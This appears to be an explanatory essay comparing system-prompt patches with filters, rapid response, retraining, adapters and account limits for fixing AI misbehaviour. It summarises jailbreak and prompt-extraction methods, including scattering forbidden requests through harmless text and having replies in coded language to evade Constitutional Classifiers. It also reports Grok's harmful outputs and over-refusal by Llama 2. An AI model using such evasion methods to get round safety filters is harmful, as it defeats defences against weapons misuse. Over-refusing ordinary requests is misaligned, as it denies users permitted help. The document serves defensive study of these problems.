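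One added line can make a product worse at its main job. On 16 April 2026, Anthropic added an instruction to the system prompt of Claude Code, its programming assistant, to make it less wordy. Together with other prompt changes, the instruction reduced the quality of Claude's code, though a test of wordiness alone would have made it look successful. Anthropic removed it four days later. The instruction was one of several changes behind a period of user complaints, and Anthropic did not at first reproduce the problems in its tests or its own use of the product.

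Three months later, Anthropic cut more than 80% of Claude Code's system prompt for its newest models, including Opus 5 and Fable 5. *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026) reports no measurable loss on the company's coding tests. When Anthropic staff read records of their own sessions, they found that a single request could contain several conflicting instructions, such as one to leave suitable documentation and another to add no comments. Some came from the system prompt and others from users or saved instructions. Claude usually worked out what the user wanted, but it had to work through the conflict first.

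Many of the deleted lines had been patches for older models. One was an instruction for Claude to write no comments in code by default and never more than one short line. Anthropic knew this was wrong for some users and for unusually complex code, but accepted that because older models often wrote incorrect comments. As the models improved, the rule became less useful but still caused the same problems.

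Anthropic had already made a smaller cut to the prompt. *Claude Code 2.0 System Prompt Changes* (2025) compares versions from before and after a new model was released in September 2025. Anthropic removed 26 lines and added seven, shortening the prompt from 188 lines to 169. Some of the removed lines looked like hot-fixes that the new model no longer needed.

Leftover instructions can also make a better model perform worse. Breunig describes a user whose saved instructions for making slides gave terrible results with Fable 5. The results improved greatly after the user deleted much of the text. Breunig suspects that newer models follow instructions more literally and so apply rough guidelines as rigid rules. For example, Fable 5's prompt specified how many searches to make for questions of different difficulty. The next version calls for as many as a good answer needs, "and no more".

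These findings don't show that a developer can safely delete most of a safety prompt. Anthropic's result comes from coding tests, which would not reveal whether Claude had become more willing to help with a crime. Anthropic advises users not to overload Claude with instructions, but makes an exception for "highly important areas". Five weeks after announcing the cut to Claude Code's prompt, it added the long copyright rule to the prompt for its chat app. The system card also shows that the app's safety instructions help.

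### Naming what is forbidden

The line that bans mentions of goblins in Codex puts the word "goblins" into the model's input every time. Models often reuse words from their input, so a ban could in principle make the model more likely to use the forbidden word.

*Can Large Language Models Truly Understand Prompts?* (Jang, Ye and Seo, 2022) tested models on negated versions of nine tasks, which asked for an incorrect answer instead of a correct one. Larger models usually do better on language tasks, but on these they did worse. This gives some reason to worry, because it shows that the models of the time handled negation badly, but it doesn't show that forbidding a word makes a model more likely to use it.

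Castricato, Lile and colleagues (2024) tested something closer to a prompt patch in *Suppressing Pink Elephants with Direct Principle Feedback*, where they told models to avoid one subject and discuss another instead. A Llama 2 model they trained for this did significantly better than one that only received the instruction, and about as well as GPT-4. So with only the instruction, small models often mentioned the forbidden subject, while a more capable model avoided it much better.

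Developers' experience also suggests that banning words can help. Anthropic brought back its ban on "honestly" after trying a model without it, though this case comes without measurements. McCauley and colleagues found that models kept to a list of permitted topics much more reliably than they obeyed a ban on tools. The two rules differ in subject as well as form, so this result doesn't show that positive wording works better.

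A direct test would run the same conversations with no rule, with a ban, and with a positive instruction that doesn't name the forbidden thing. OpenAI has made part of this test easy for Codex by publishing the command that removes the goblin line.

Examples in a prompt can influence a model's replies more than bans do. When Willison tried the hedgehog request, the reply repeated the prompt's sample answer almost word for word, including the skateboarding axolotl. Willison wondered whether Fable 5.1 would now be slightly more likely to mention axolotls in other conversations. In The Decoder's *Anthropic says it cut 80 percent of Claude Code's system prompt*, Thariq Shihipar of Anthropic describes a similar effect in Claude Code, saying that examples "tend to constrain" the newest models, which can produce better ideas than the ones they are shown. Anthropic now relies less on both examples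 and "do not do this" rules.

A model can also obey a ban in an unhelpful way. Fable 5's prompt discouraged bullet points without giving a reason. Breunig thinks this partly explains why Fable 5 and Opus 5 packed curt points into dense paragraphs that read like bulleted lists with the bullets removed. The prompt for Fable 5.1 allows lists where they help and explains that formatting can feel too formal in a personal conversation. In Claude Code, Anthropic replaced the ban on comments with an instruction to match the style of the surrounding code, which tells the model what to aim for and leaves room for exceptions.

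### Exposing the rules

A customer who reads "Never offer discounts" in the lamp shop's prompt learns that the assistant might offer a discount and that the rule doesn't mention loyalty schemes. According to Neumann and colleagues, companies' stated reasons for keeping prompts secret include protecting commercial information, making prompt injection harder and preserving safety rules.

A popular product's prompt is hard to keep secret because users get models to output their instructions and then post the results. Analytics Vidhya describes a public collection of such prompts that more than 55,000 people have bookmarked. It contains a long version of the Fable 5 prompt, including instructions for tools and memory, while Anthropic publishes only a shorter core. Breunig was analysing a copy of Fable 5.1's prompt from the same collection six days after the model's release.

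Some prompts are harder to extract than others, and hierarchy training helps to protect them. *I'll Have a Raw JSON, Please* (El Yadini, 2026) describes a security test of a company's customer-support assistant. The testers never obtained the system prompt in more than 200 attempts. But after 129 failures, they tried a different kind of request and obtained internal documents, details of the assistant's tools and the output of its safety classifier. Attackers may therefore learn what a product guards against without seeing its prompt. The test covered only one assistant, which was not yet in service, so it can't show how often other prompts would resist extraction.

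Anthropic's system prompt for Claude is an example of the tension between secrecy and openness. It tells Claude not to reveal where it draws the line on child safety, but Anthropic publishes the prompt, including those rules. The prompt also names six kinds of reminder or warning that Anthropic may send Claude during a conversation, for example when a classifier detects something.

Publishing system prompts also lets outsiders check what a company has changed. Anthropic's archive goes back to July 2024, and Willison has turned it into a record that shows each edit word by word. A program checks for new versions every day and has an OpenAI model summarise them rather than Claude, because instructions in Claude's own system prompt might affect its summaries. In April 2026, Willison called Anthropic the only major AI company that published the prompts for its chat products, although xAI had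 also published Grok's in 2025.

One argument for publishing system prompts is that outsiders have already caught mistakes in them, such as the line in Grok's instructions that protected Musk and Trump. Users had to extract that line. When a prompt is published, people can check it without knowing how to extract it or wondering whether the model invented the text.

A readable prompt can also mislead regulators. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI and a US executive order on "woke AI" both treat system prompts as something governments can oversee, and Neumann and colleagues warn that this can create a "false sense of control". A regulator who read Llama 2's default prompt would have seen sensible advice to be careful, with no hint that the model would refuse to discuss *Call of Duty*.

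Public records of prompts can also be incomplete. Anthropic doesn't publish Claude Code's system prompt, so the comparison of its 2025 versions relied on the parts users can see while the program runs. Readers of Grok's published prompt might never have seen the old instructions that xAI blamed for the antisemitic posts of July 2025.

It is harder to say how much publication helps attackers. Researchers could measure this by giving a prompt to one group of attackers and withholding it from another. The difference would probably be small for a widely used product whose prompt has already leaked, and larger for a small business like the lamp shop, whose prompt few people have tried to extract. But even without the lamp shop's prompt, a persistent customer can learn much of what the rule covers by asking for a discount in several ways and reading the refusals.

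## Which other fixes work better, and when is a prompt patch enough?

A customer who has worked out what the rule "Never offer discounts" covers can keep looking for a request it doesn't cover. The lamp shop could keep improving the rule, or it could make its checkout software reject any price below the catalogue price. The assistant might still promise ten per cent off, but the checkout wouldn't apply it.

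### Removing the power to act

The checkout enforces the limit by comparing two numbers, without reading the conversation, so a more persuasive message makes no difference. A customer would need a software fault or a staff member's password to get round it. The limit still applies if the model is replaced or a prompt injection misleads the assistant. Similarly, an email assistant that can only write drafts can't follow instructions on a web page to forward private data, provided the user reads each draft before sending it.

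This fix makes the assistant less useful. The shop can recover some of that usefulness by letting the assistant approve small refunds and passing larger ones to staff, but it then also needs a cap on refunds per customer.

This kind of limit works on actions, but many harms consist of words or pictures, such as flattering a user or explaining how to make a weapon. The developer could switch off a whole feature, such as editing photographs of people, but it can't switch off conversation in a chatbot. The lamp shop should also keep its prompt line, because customers will be annoyed if the model promises them a discount that the checkout then rejects.

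### Filters on requests and replies

When the harm is in the reply itself, a filter can block the reply before the user sees it. The best-documented filters are Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which guard against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Their "constitution" is a list of allowed and forbidden kinds of content, separate from the document that describes Claude's character. It might allow recipes for mustard but forbid recipes for mustard gas.

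*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes how Anthropic turns the list into a filter. A model that was never trained to refuse writes thousands of requests and replies of each kind. Software then translates and rewords them and imitates known jailbreaks. The researchers train one classifier on the requests and another on the replies, adding ordinary harmless requests to limit false alarms. The reply classifier updates its score after every token, so it can stop an answer partway through.

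To cover a new threat, Anthropic edits the list, generates new examples and retrains the classifier. This takes longer than rewriting the policy in the prompt of a classifier such as gpt-oss-safeguard. Anthropic first tried prompted classifiers, but found that training let it correct weaknesses more systematically and made the classifier cheaper to run.

Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that 183 of them took an active part, spending more than 3,000 hours over two months. They could win up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak that got detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions. Nobody found one, though one report looked like a success until Anthropic discovered that a software error had let through up to 128 tokens after the filter flagged a reply. The prototype refused too many harmless requests to be ready for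 use.

Anthropic then tested an improved version of the filter on 10,000 machine-written jailbreaks. The jailbreaks succeeded 86% of the time without the filter and 4.4% with it. The filter raised refusals of ordinary requests by 0.38 percentage points, which could have been chance in a sample of 5,000 conversations. It also increased computation by 23.7%.

The 4.4% comes from a static test. In February 2025, Anthropic let the public attack the filter for a week, with eight questions about chemical weapons. For five days none of the 339 participants got past all eight. Then four did, one of them with a universal jailbreak. An automatic grader told participants when an answer was detailed enough, which a real attacker would have to find out in a laboratory. Anthropic also left the filter unchanged all week, but in a real product it could have updated the filter and investigated people who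 kept triggering it.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the successor and reports two weaknesses in the older design. Attackers could scatter a forbidden request through harmless-looking text, or have the model reply in coded language that seemed harmless to a classifier that saw only the reply. Such disguises also make the model less accurate. Two of these attacks cut Claude Opus 4's score on a set of difficult science questions from 74.2% to 32.3% in one case and 49% in the other. Errors on that scale matter most to an attacker who lacks the expertise to spot them, though a better disguise might cause fewer errors.

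The new filter reads each reply together with the request. To save money, a very cheap detector first monitors the model's internal activity and passes about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier. The table compares the older design with three versions of the new one. A "serious jailbreak" is a method that got the model to answer more than five of eight forbidden questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

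| Filter | Serious jailbreaks found | Attempts | Ordinary traffic refused | Computing cost, compared with the older design |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Older design | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% | 100% |
| Reply read with request | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% | 150% |
| The same, in two stages | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% | 28% |
| Final version, with the cheap detector | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% | 3.5% |

The cost saving is large and clear. The security gain is less certain because the counts of serious jailbreaks are so small. At the older design's rate, 198,000 attempts would turn up about four serious jailbreaks on average, but would turn up one or none about 12% of the time by chance. It is encouraging that nobody found a universal jailbreak for the final version in about 1,700 hours. But bounty hunters didn't find one for the two-stage version either, and experts outside the bounty programme later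 did, with a lot of effort and automated tools.

These filters cover only what their makers trained them to recognise. Anthropic's weapons filter, for example, does not block song lyrics. A filter would also work poorly against flattery, because blocking a flattering reply leaves the user with no answer.

### Rapid response

Someone will eventually find an attack that a filter misses, so it matters how fast the developer can update the filter. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) proposed accepting that some jailbreaks will succeed and focusing on blocking each new kind soon after it first appears.

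They tested the idea on six kinds of jailbreak. For each kind, the defender saw as few as one successful example, and a language model wrote 1,000 similar attacks aimed at other forbidden requests. The researchers used these attacks to build five defences for GPT-4o and two small open models. The best defence, a filter trained on the machine-written attacks, cut the success rate of further attacks of the same kinds by 99.6% and of altered versions by 93.6%, with little effect on harmless requests.

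Another of the five defences resembled a prompt patch. A language model wrote a passage of text and revised it until it neutralised the known attacks, and the passage was then added to the end of each user's message. When the defences had only the original examples, this prompt beat the trained filter, which let through about 12% of attacks. With 1,000 variants of each example, the filter let through only about 1.3%, while the prompt hardly improved. A developer who has seen one attack and has an hour to respond may therefore do best to start with a prompt, then replace it with a filter after generating examples and training on them.

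Peng and colleagues chose the altered attacks for this test in advance, and they warn that attackers who know how the defence works may design attacks to exploit it. The researchers also assumed that the developer could recognise a successful jailbreak afterwards, which is difficult if nobody reports it and the reply is in code.

Later researchers automated more of the process. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) describes a filter that keeps learning from requests unlike those in its training. Such a filter could forget how to handle familiar kinds of request as it learns new ones. After its updates, AdaptiveGuard scored 85% on familiar kinds, against 80% for the best alternative, on a measure that counts both missed attacks and false alarms. *GuardrailAgent* (2026) searches for newly published jailbreak collections and research papers on a schedule its user sets, such as weekly. It can learn quickly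 from published attacks, but its searches won't find private ones.

*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that Sangfor, a Chinese security company, has used a system of this kind in its product since April 2026. Staff confirm a new threat and supply at least 30 examples. Language models use these to write about 4,000 training examples, half of them harmless. For gambling, the harmless half might include advice on quitting, so that the filter doesn't learn to block the whole subject. The system then retrains the filter and checks the result.

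An update takes 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of staff time, compared with 40 to 90 hours by hand. In two months the system handled 14 of 15 new threats without staff taking over. These are the company's own results. Attackers have the time an update takes, plus however long the threat goes unnoticed. One of the new categories was misinformation about territorial sovereignty, so a government or company could use the system to suppress opinions it dislikes just as quickly.

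Anthropic's repair of Fable 5, which took at most 18 days, was also a rapid response to one known attack. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 as US lifts export controls* describes the repair as a single filter tuned to one technique.

### Changing the model

Retraining can remove a harmful behaviour without adding an instruction or a filter. But it is slow, can introduce new faults, and still doesn't cover unfamiliar forms of request. Rolling back to an older model is quicker, but helps only if that model lacks the fault.

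Retraining may become faster as models take over more of the work. Anthropic reports in *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* that Claude, working without human direction, trained models to reduce ten categories of bad behaviour. It improved public test scores in all ten without making the models less capable. A better test score doesn't guarantee better behaviour in a product, so a developer would still need to run its usual checks before release.

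An adapter is a small add-on that changes a model's behaviour while its original weights stay fixed. Lowet and Kurzeja trained theirs on machine-written stories and advice that illustrate Claude's constitution. To isolate the effect of the values, they then subtracted the effect of a second adapter trained on similar texts that were about careful work and had no ethical content. Their adapters protected small models much better than system prompts did on long inputs and in conversations where attackers adjusted their approach.

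Unlike a system prompt, an adapter can be made stronger or weaker by changing one number. A provider could strengthen it when a conversation looks suspicious, instead of ending the chat. But at normal strength, the adapters raised refusals of harmless but sensitive-sounding requests by 10 to 18 percentage points and made the models somewhat worse at coding and using tools. The largest model tested had 8 billion parameters, so it is unclear how well the method would work on a leading commercial model. The lamp shop couldn't use an adapter on a rented model unless the model's maker offered it.

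For businesses in that position, *Safety Context Injection* (Xu, Chang and colleagues, 2026) proposes combining a filter with a prompt. A separate model checks each request, blocks the clearly dangerous ones, and adds a short risk report in front of the user's message for the rest. The main model therefore gets a warning about the specific request instead of a general rule at the top of a long conversation. In tests on four models, this reduced the success of five kinds of jailbreak. But the model may still fail to act on the report, and the more thorough version of the check slows down the reply.

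### Limiting accounts

A developer can also restrict the user, by limiting how often they may try or by closing their account. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025) lists revoking accounts and temporarily shutting down the system among the possible responses to an imminent threat. It also allows xAI to reserve some abilities for vetted customers.

These limits make other defences more effective. If a patch fails on 2% of independent tries and the developer closes an account after five, an attacker has about a 10% chance of success with that account. The person who broke the final version of Anthropic's filter needed 30 hours, and a developer that monitors its filters could well notice someone triggering them for that long.

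An attacker can get around limits by opening more accounts, or by getting a jailbreak to work on a similar model before trying it on the target. Limits do little against people who copy a jailbreak that succeeds on the first try, and nothing against people who run an open model on their own computers. Limits can also harm innocent users. A novelist or security researcher may trigger a filter repeatedly for good reasons, and a company has to monitor private conversations to identify suspicious patterns.

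### The fixes compared

| Fix | Time to ship | Coverage | Cost to harmless users | What an attacker must do |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prompt patch | Minutes to hours | Products that use the prompt | Some extra refusals, possibly worse answers | Reword the request or draw out the conversation |
| Trained filter | About a day to a few weeks | The kinds of content in its training | False alarms, higher running costs | Disguise both the request and the reply |
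| Retraining | Weeks to months | Every product that adopts the model | Over-refusal or new faults | Find a form of request the training missed |
| Adapter | No published case in a product | Models whose maker supports it | More refusals, weaker coding | Unclear, as few people have tried |
| Account limit | Minutes, once monitoring exists | People who need an account | Mistaken suspensions, less privacy | Open new accounts or copy a working jailbreak |
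| Removing a power | Minutes to switch off, longer to rebuild | Actions and features, not conversation | Loss of a useful function | Find a fault in the software or steal a login |

Most of these fixes work best together. A person who wants a weapon recipe from a well-defended product has to overcome the model's training, hide the request and reply from the filter, and do both before the company closes the account. Each defence also makes the others harder to study, because an attacker whose request fails may not know which one stopped it.

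### Why developers patch prompts anyway

The table understates the practical advantages of a prompt patch for people who run AI products. The lamp shop's owner can write one without an engineer, and trying it costs almost nothing. If it goes wrong, the owner can delete it, whereas retraining a model is harder to undo. Some of the research in Neumann and colleagues' review also praises prompts as a way to change a model's behaviour immediately without retraining it.

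A patch can also prevent much casual misuse. Most people who ask a shop's chatbot for a discount won't keep trying for long. In Lowet and Kurzeja's tests, a safety prompt almost completely stopped attacks that used one fixed disguise, but barely slowed attackers who adapted over a conversation. The first result matters more to a product's owner than the second if most of the misuse comes from people who copy a phrase and give up when it fails.

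Critics reply that a patch is so easy to make that people can mistake it for a finished repair. Neumann and colleagues call one version of this the "compliance illusion", in which a prompt may state exactly the principle a regulator wants while the model follows it only some of the time. They also worry that prompts will become the default remedy even where a sturdier one is available, and that developers will apply them to more and more problems without evidence that they work for each, leaving users to discover the failures.

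This criticism is strongest when nobody looks for the cause. xAI's ban on death penalty answers may have been the only fix, since it is unclear whether the promised permanent one ever came. OpenAI's line about goblins was just as crude but a reasonable stopgap, because the company also found the cause and corrected it.

### When a patch is enough

The answer depends on how bad one failure would be, whether anyone wants the behaviour, and how many tries they get.

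Suppose 1,000 people each ask a chatbot once for something forbidden, and ten determined people each try 100 times. A patch cuts the chance of success per try from 20% to 2%, and the tries are independent. The number of casual users who succeed falls from 200 to 20, but the number of determined users who succeed falls only from ten to about nine. If they want a 10% discount on a lamp, the patch has solved most of the problem. If they want help with a biological weapon, those nine people matter most, and the patch has hardly reduced their number. Closing each account after five tries would reduce the nine to about one, unless they opened new accounts.

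Peng and colleagues similarly conclude that rapid response suits harms that are individually small or that require a long series of exchanges, because the developer has time to notice and react. It is inadequate where one reply can cause serious damage, since the damage is done before the developer sees the first example.

Severity also depends on what the model can do. In December 2025, xAI used filters against requests about biological and chemical weapons, but relied on training and instructions to prevent help with cyber attacks. It justified this by citing outside tests in which its models were worse at hacking than human professionals. A developer that reasons this way has to reconsider its defences with each new model, since a prompt that is adequate now may be dangerously inadequate for a more capable model.

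A patch is enough for a harmless habit that nobody tries to trigger, such as talk of goblins, at least until a better model arrives. It can also be enough for minor behaviours that people do try to trigger, if the owner can tolerate some failures. The shop should limit discounts at checkout, though, because that limit is easy to add and certain to work.

Some behaviour, such as encouraging a distressed person's delusions, is dangerous even though nobody wants it. The developer should patch it within hours, but should also start on a rollback or retraining the same day. It should test the patch in long conversations, where instructions tend to weaken.

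When users want something that does serious harm, a prompt patch can only reduce the damage while the developer prepares a filter or removes the feature. Grok's sexualised pictures of real people were one example. Plain requests produced them, many users wanted them, and each picture could hurt its subject as soon as somebody shared it. xAI could have switched off the editing of photographs of people until it had a tested filter. Users with innocent edits would have lost the feature for a while, but that harm would have been small by comparison.

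### How to patch a prompt

A careful developer can still make a patch in a few hours. For the lamp shop, the procedure might go as follows:

1. **Reproduce the fault.** The shop sends the original customer's message 100 times, with the same model and the complete input, because the answers vary. It then removes lines from the prompt one at a time. If the discounts stop when "try to close the sale" goes, deleting that line may work better than adding a ban.
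2. **Edit the prompt.** The new wording should be short and make its purpose clear, such as "Never agree to a price below the listed one, whatever the reduction is called."
3. **Test the edit.** The tests should include reworded requests for discounts, long conversations, and harmless questions such as the January sale price. They should also cover ordinary work such as tracing an order. Somebody other than the author should choose some of them, and the shop should decide in advance what score is good enough.
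4. **Get a second person's approval.** The software should refuse to publish an edit without it.
5. **Log the change.** The entry should give the old and new text, the reason, the test results and the names of the author and approver.
6. **Set a date for replacement.** One named person should remove the line on that date, or whenever the model changes, and repeat the tests. If the fault has gone, the line can stay out.

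The number of tests limits what the shop can conclude. If a patch fails 3% of the time, it has about a 5% chance of passing 100 tests in a row (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). So 100 passes in a row give reasonable confidence only that the failure rate on those messages is below about 3%. To be as confident that the rate is below 0.1%, the shop would need about 3,000 passes in a row, and software can run that many tests overnight. Repeating the tests doesn't show how the patch handles phrasings they leave out.

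In an emergency, a developer may have to publish a patch after a few minutes of testing and finish the rest the next day. The risk is usually acceptable because a patch is easy to reverse. The developer should still get the second approval, since it takes only a few minutes if somebody is on call.

xAI's promises after the "white genocide" replies of May 2025 covered part of this procedure. Reviewing every edit provides the second approval, publishing the prompts gives outsiders a partial log, and monitoring Grok's answers helps to find faults. But xAI did not promise to test edits on reworded or harmless requests, or to set dates for removing them.

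Tests also need to run on the complete input that the model receives. If xAI's account of Grok's antisemitic posts in July 2025 is right, the harmful instructions came from the surrounding code, so a reviewer who read only the current prompt file would have missed them.

xAI's framework from that December lists system prompts as a safeguard, alongside training and filters. It makes people responsible for particular risks and for audits, but has no procedure for reviewing or testing prompt edits. Its release thresholds require a model to answer fewer than one in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry. That is lenient for this subject, because if each try had a 5% chance of success, an attacker would have better than even odds of succeeding within 14 tries.

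Neumann and colleagues recommend a fuller procedure than xAI promised. They want developers to test prompts systematically against clear thresholds before release, and to record each version and the reason for the change. They also want tests to cover the instructions that other companies add, since the lamp shop's rule may conflict with a message from the model's maker that the shop can't see. They don't propose setting a date for replacing each patch, though a date would make it harder for a temporary fix to become permanent through neglect.

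Regulators don't yet require most of this. The EU's code of practice expects providers of the most advanced models to give evaluators the system prompt, but Neumann and colleagues point out that the code doesn't require a log of changes or a new evaluation after an edit. A company could therefore replace a prompt the day after an evaluator approved it.
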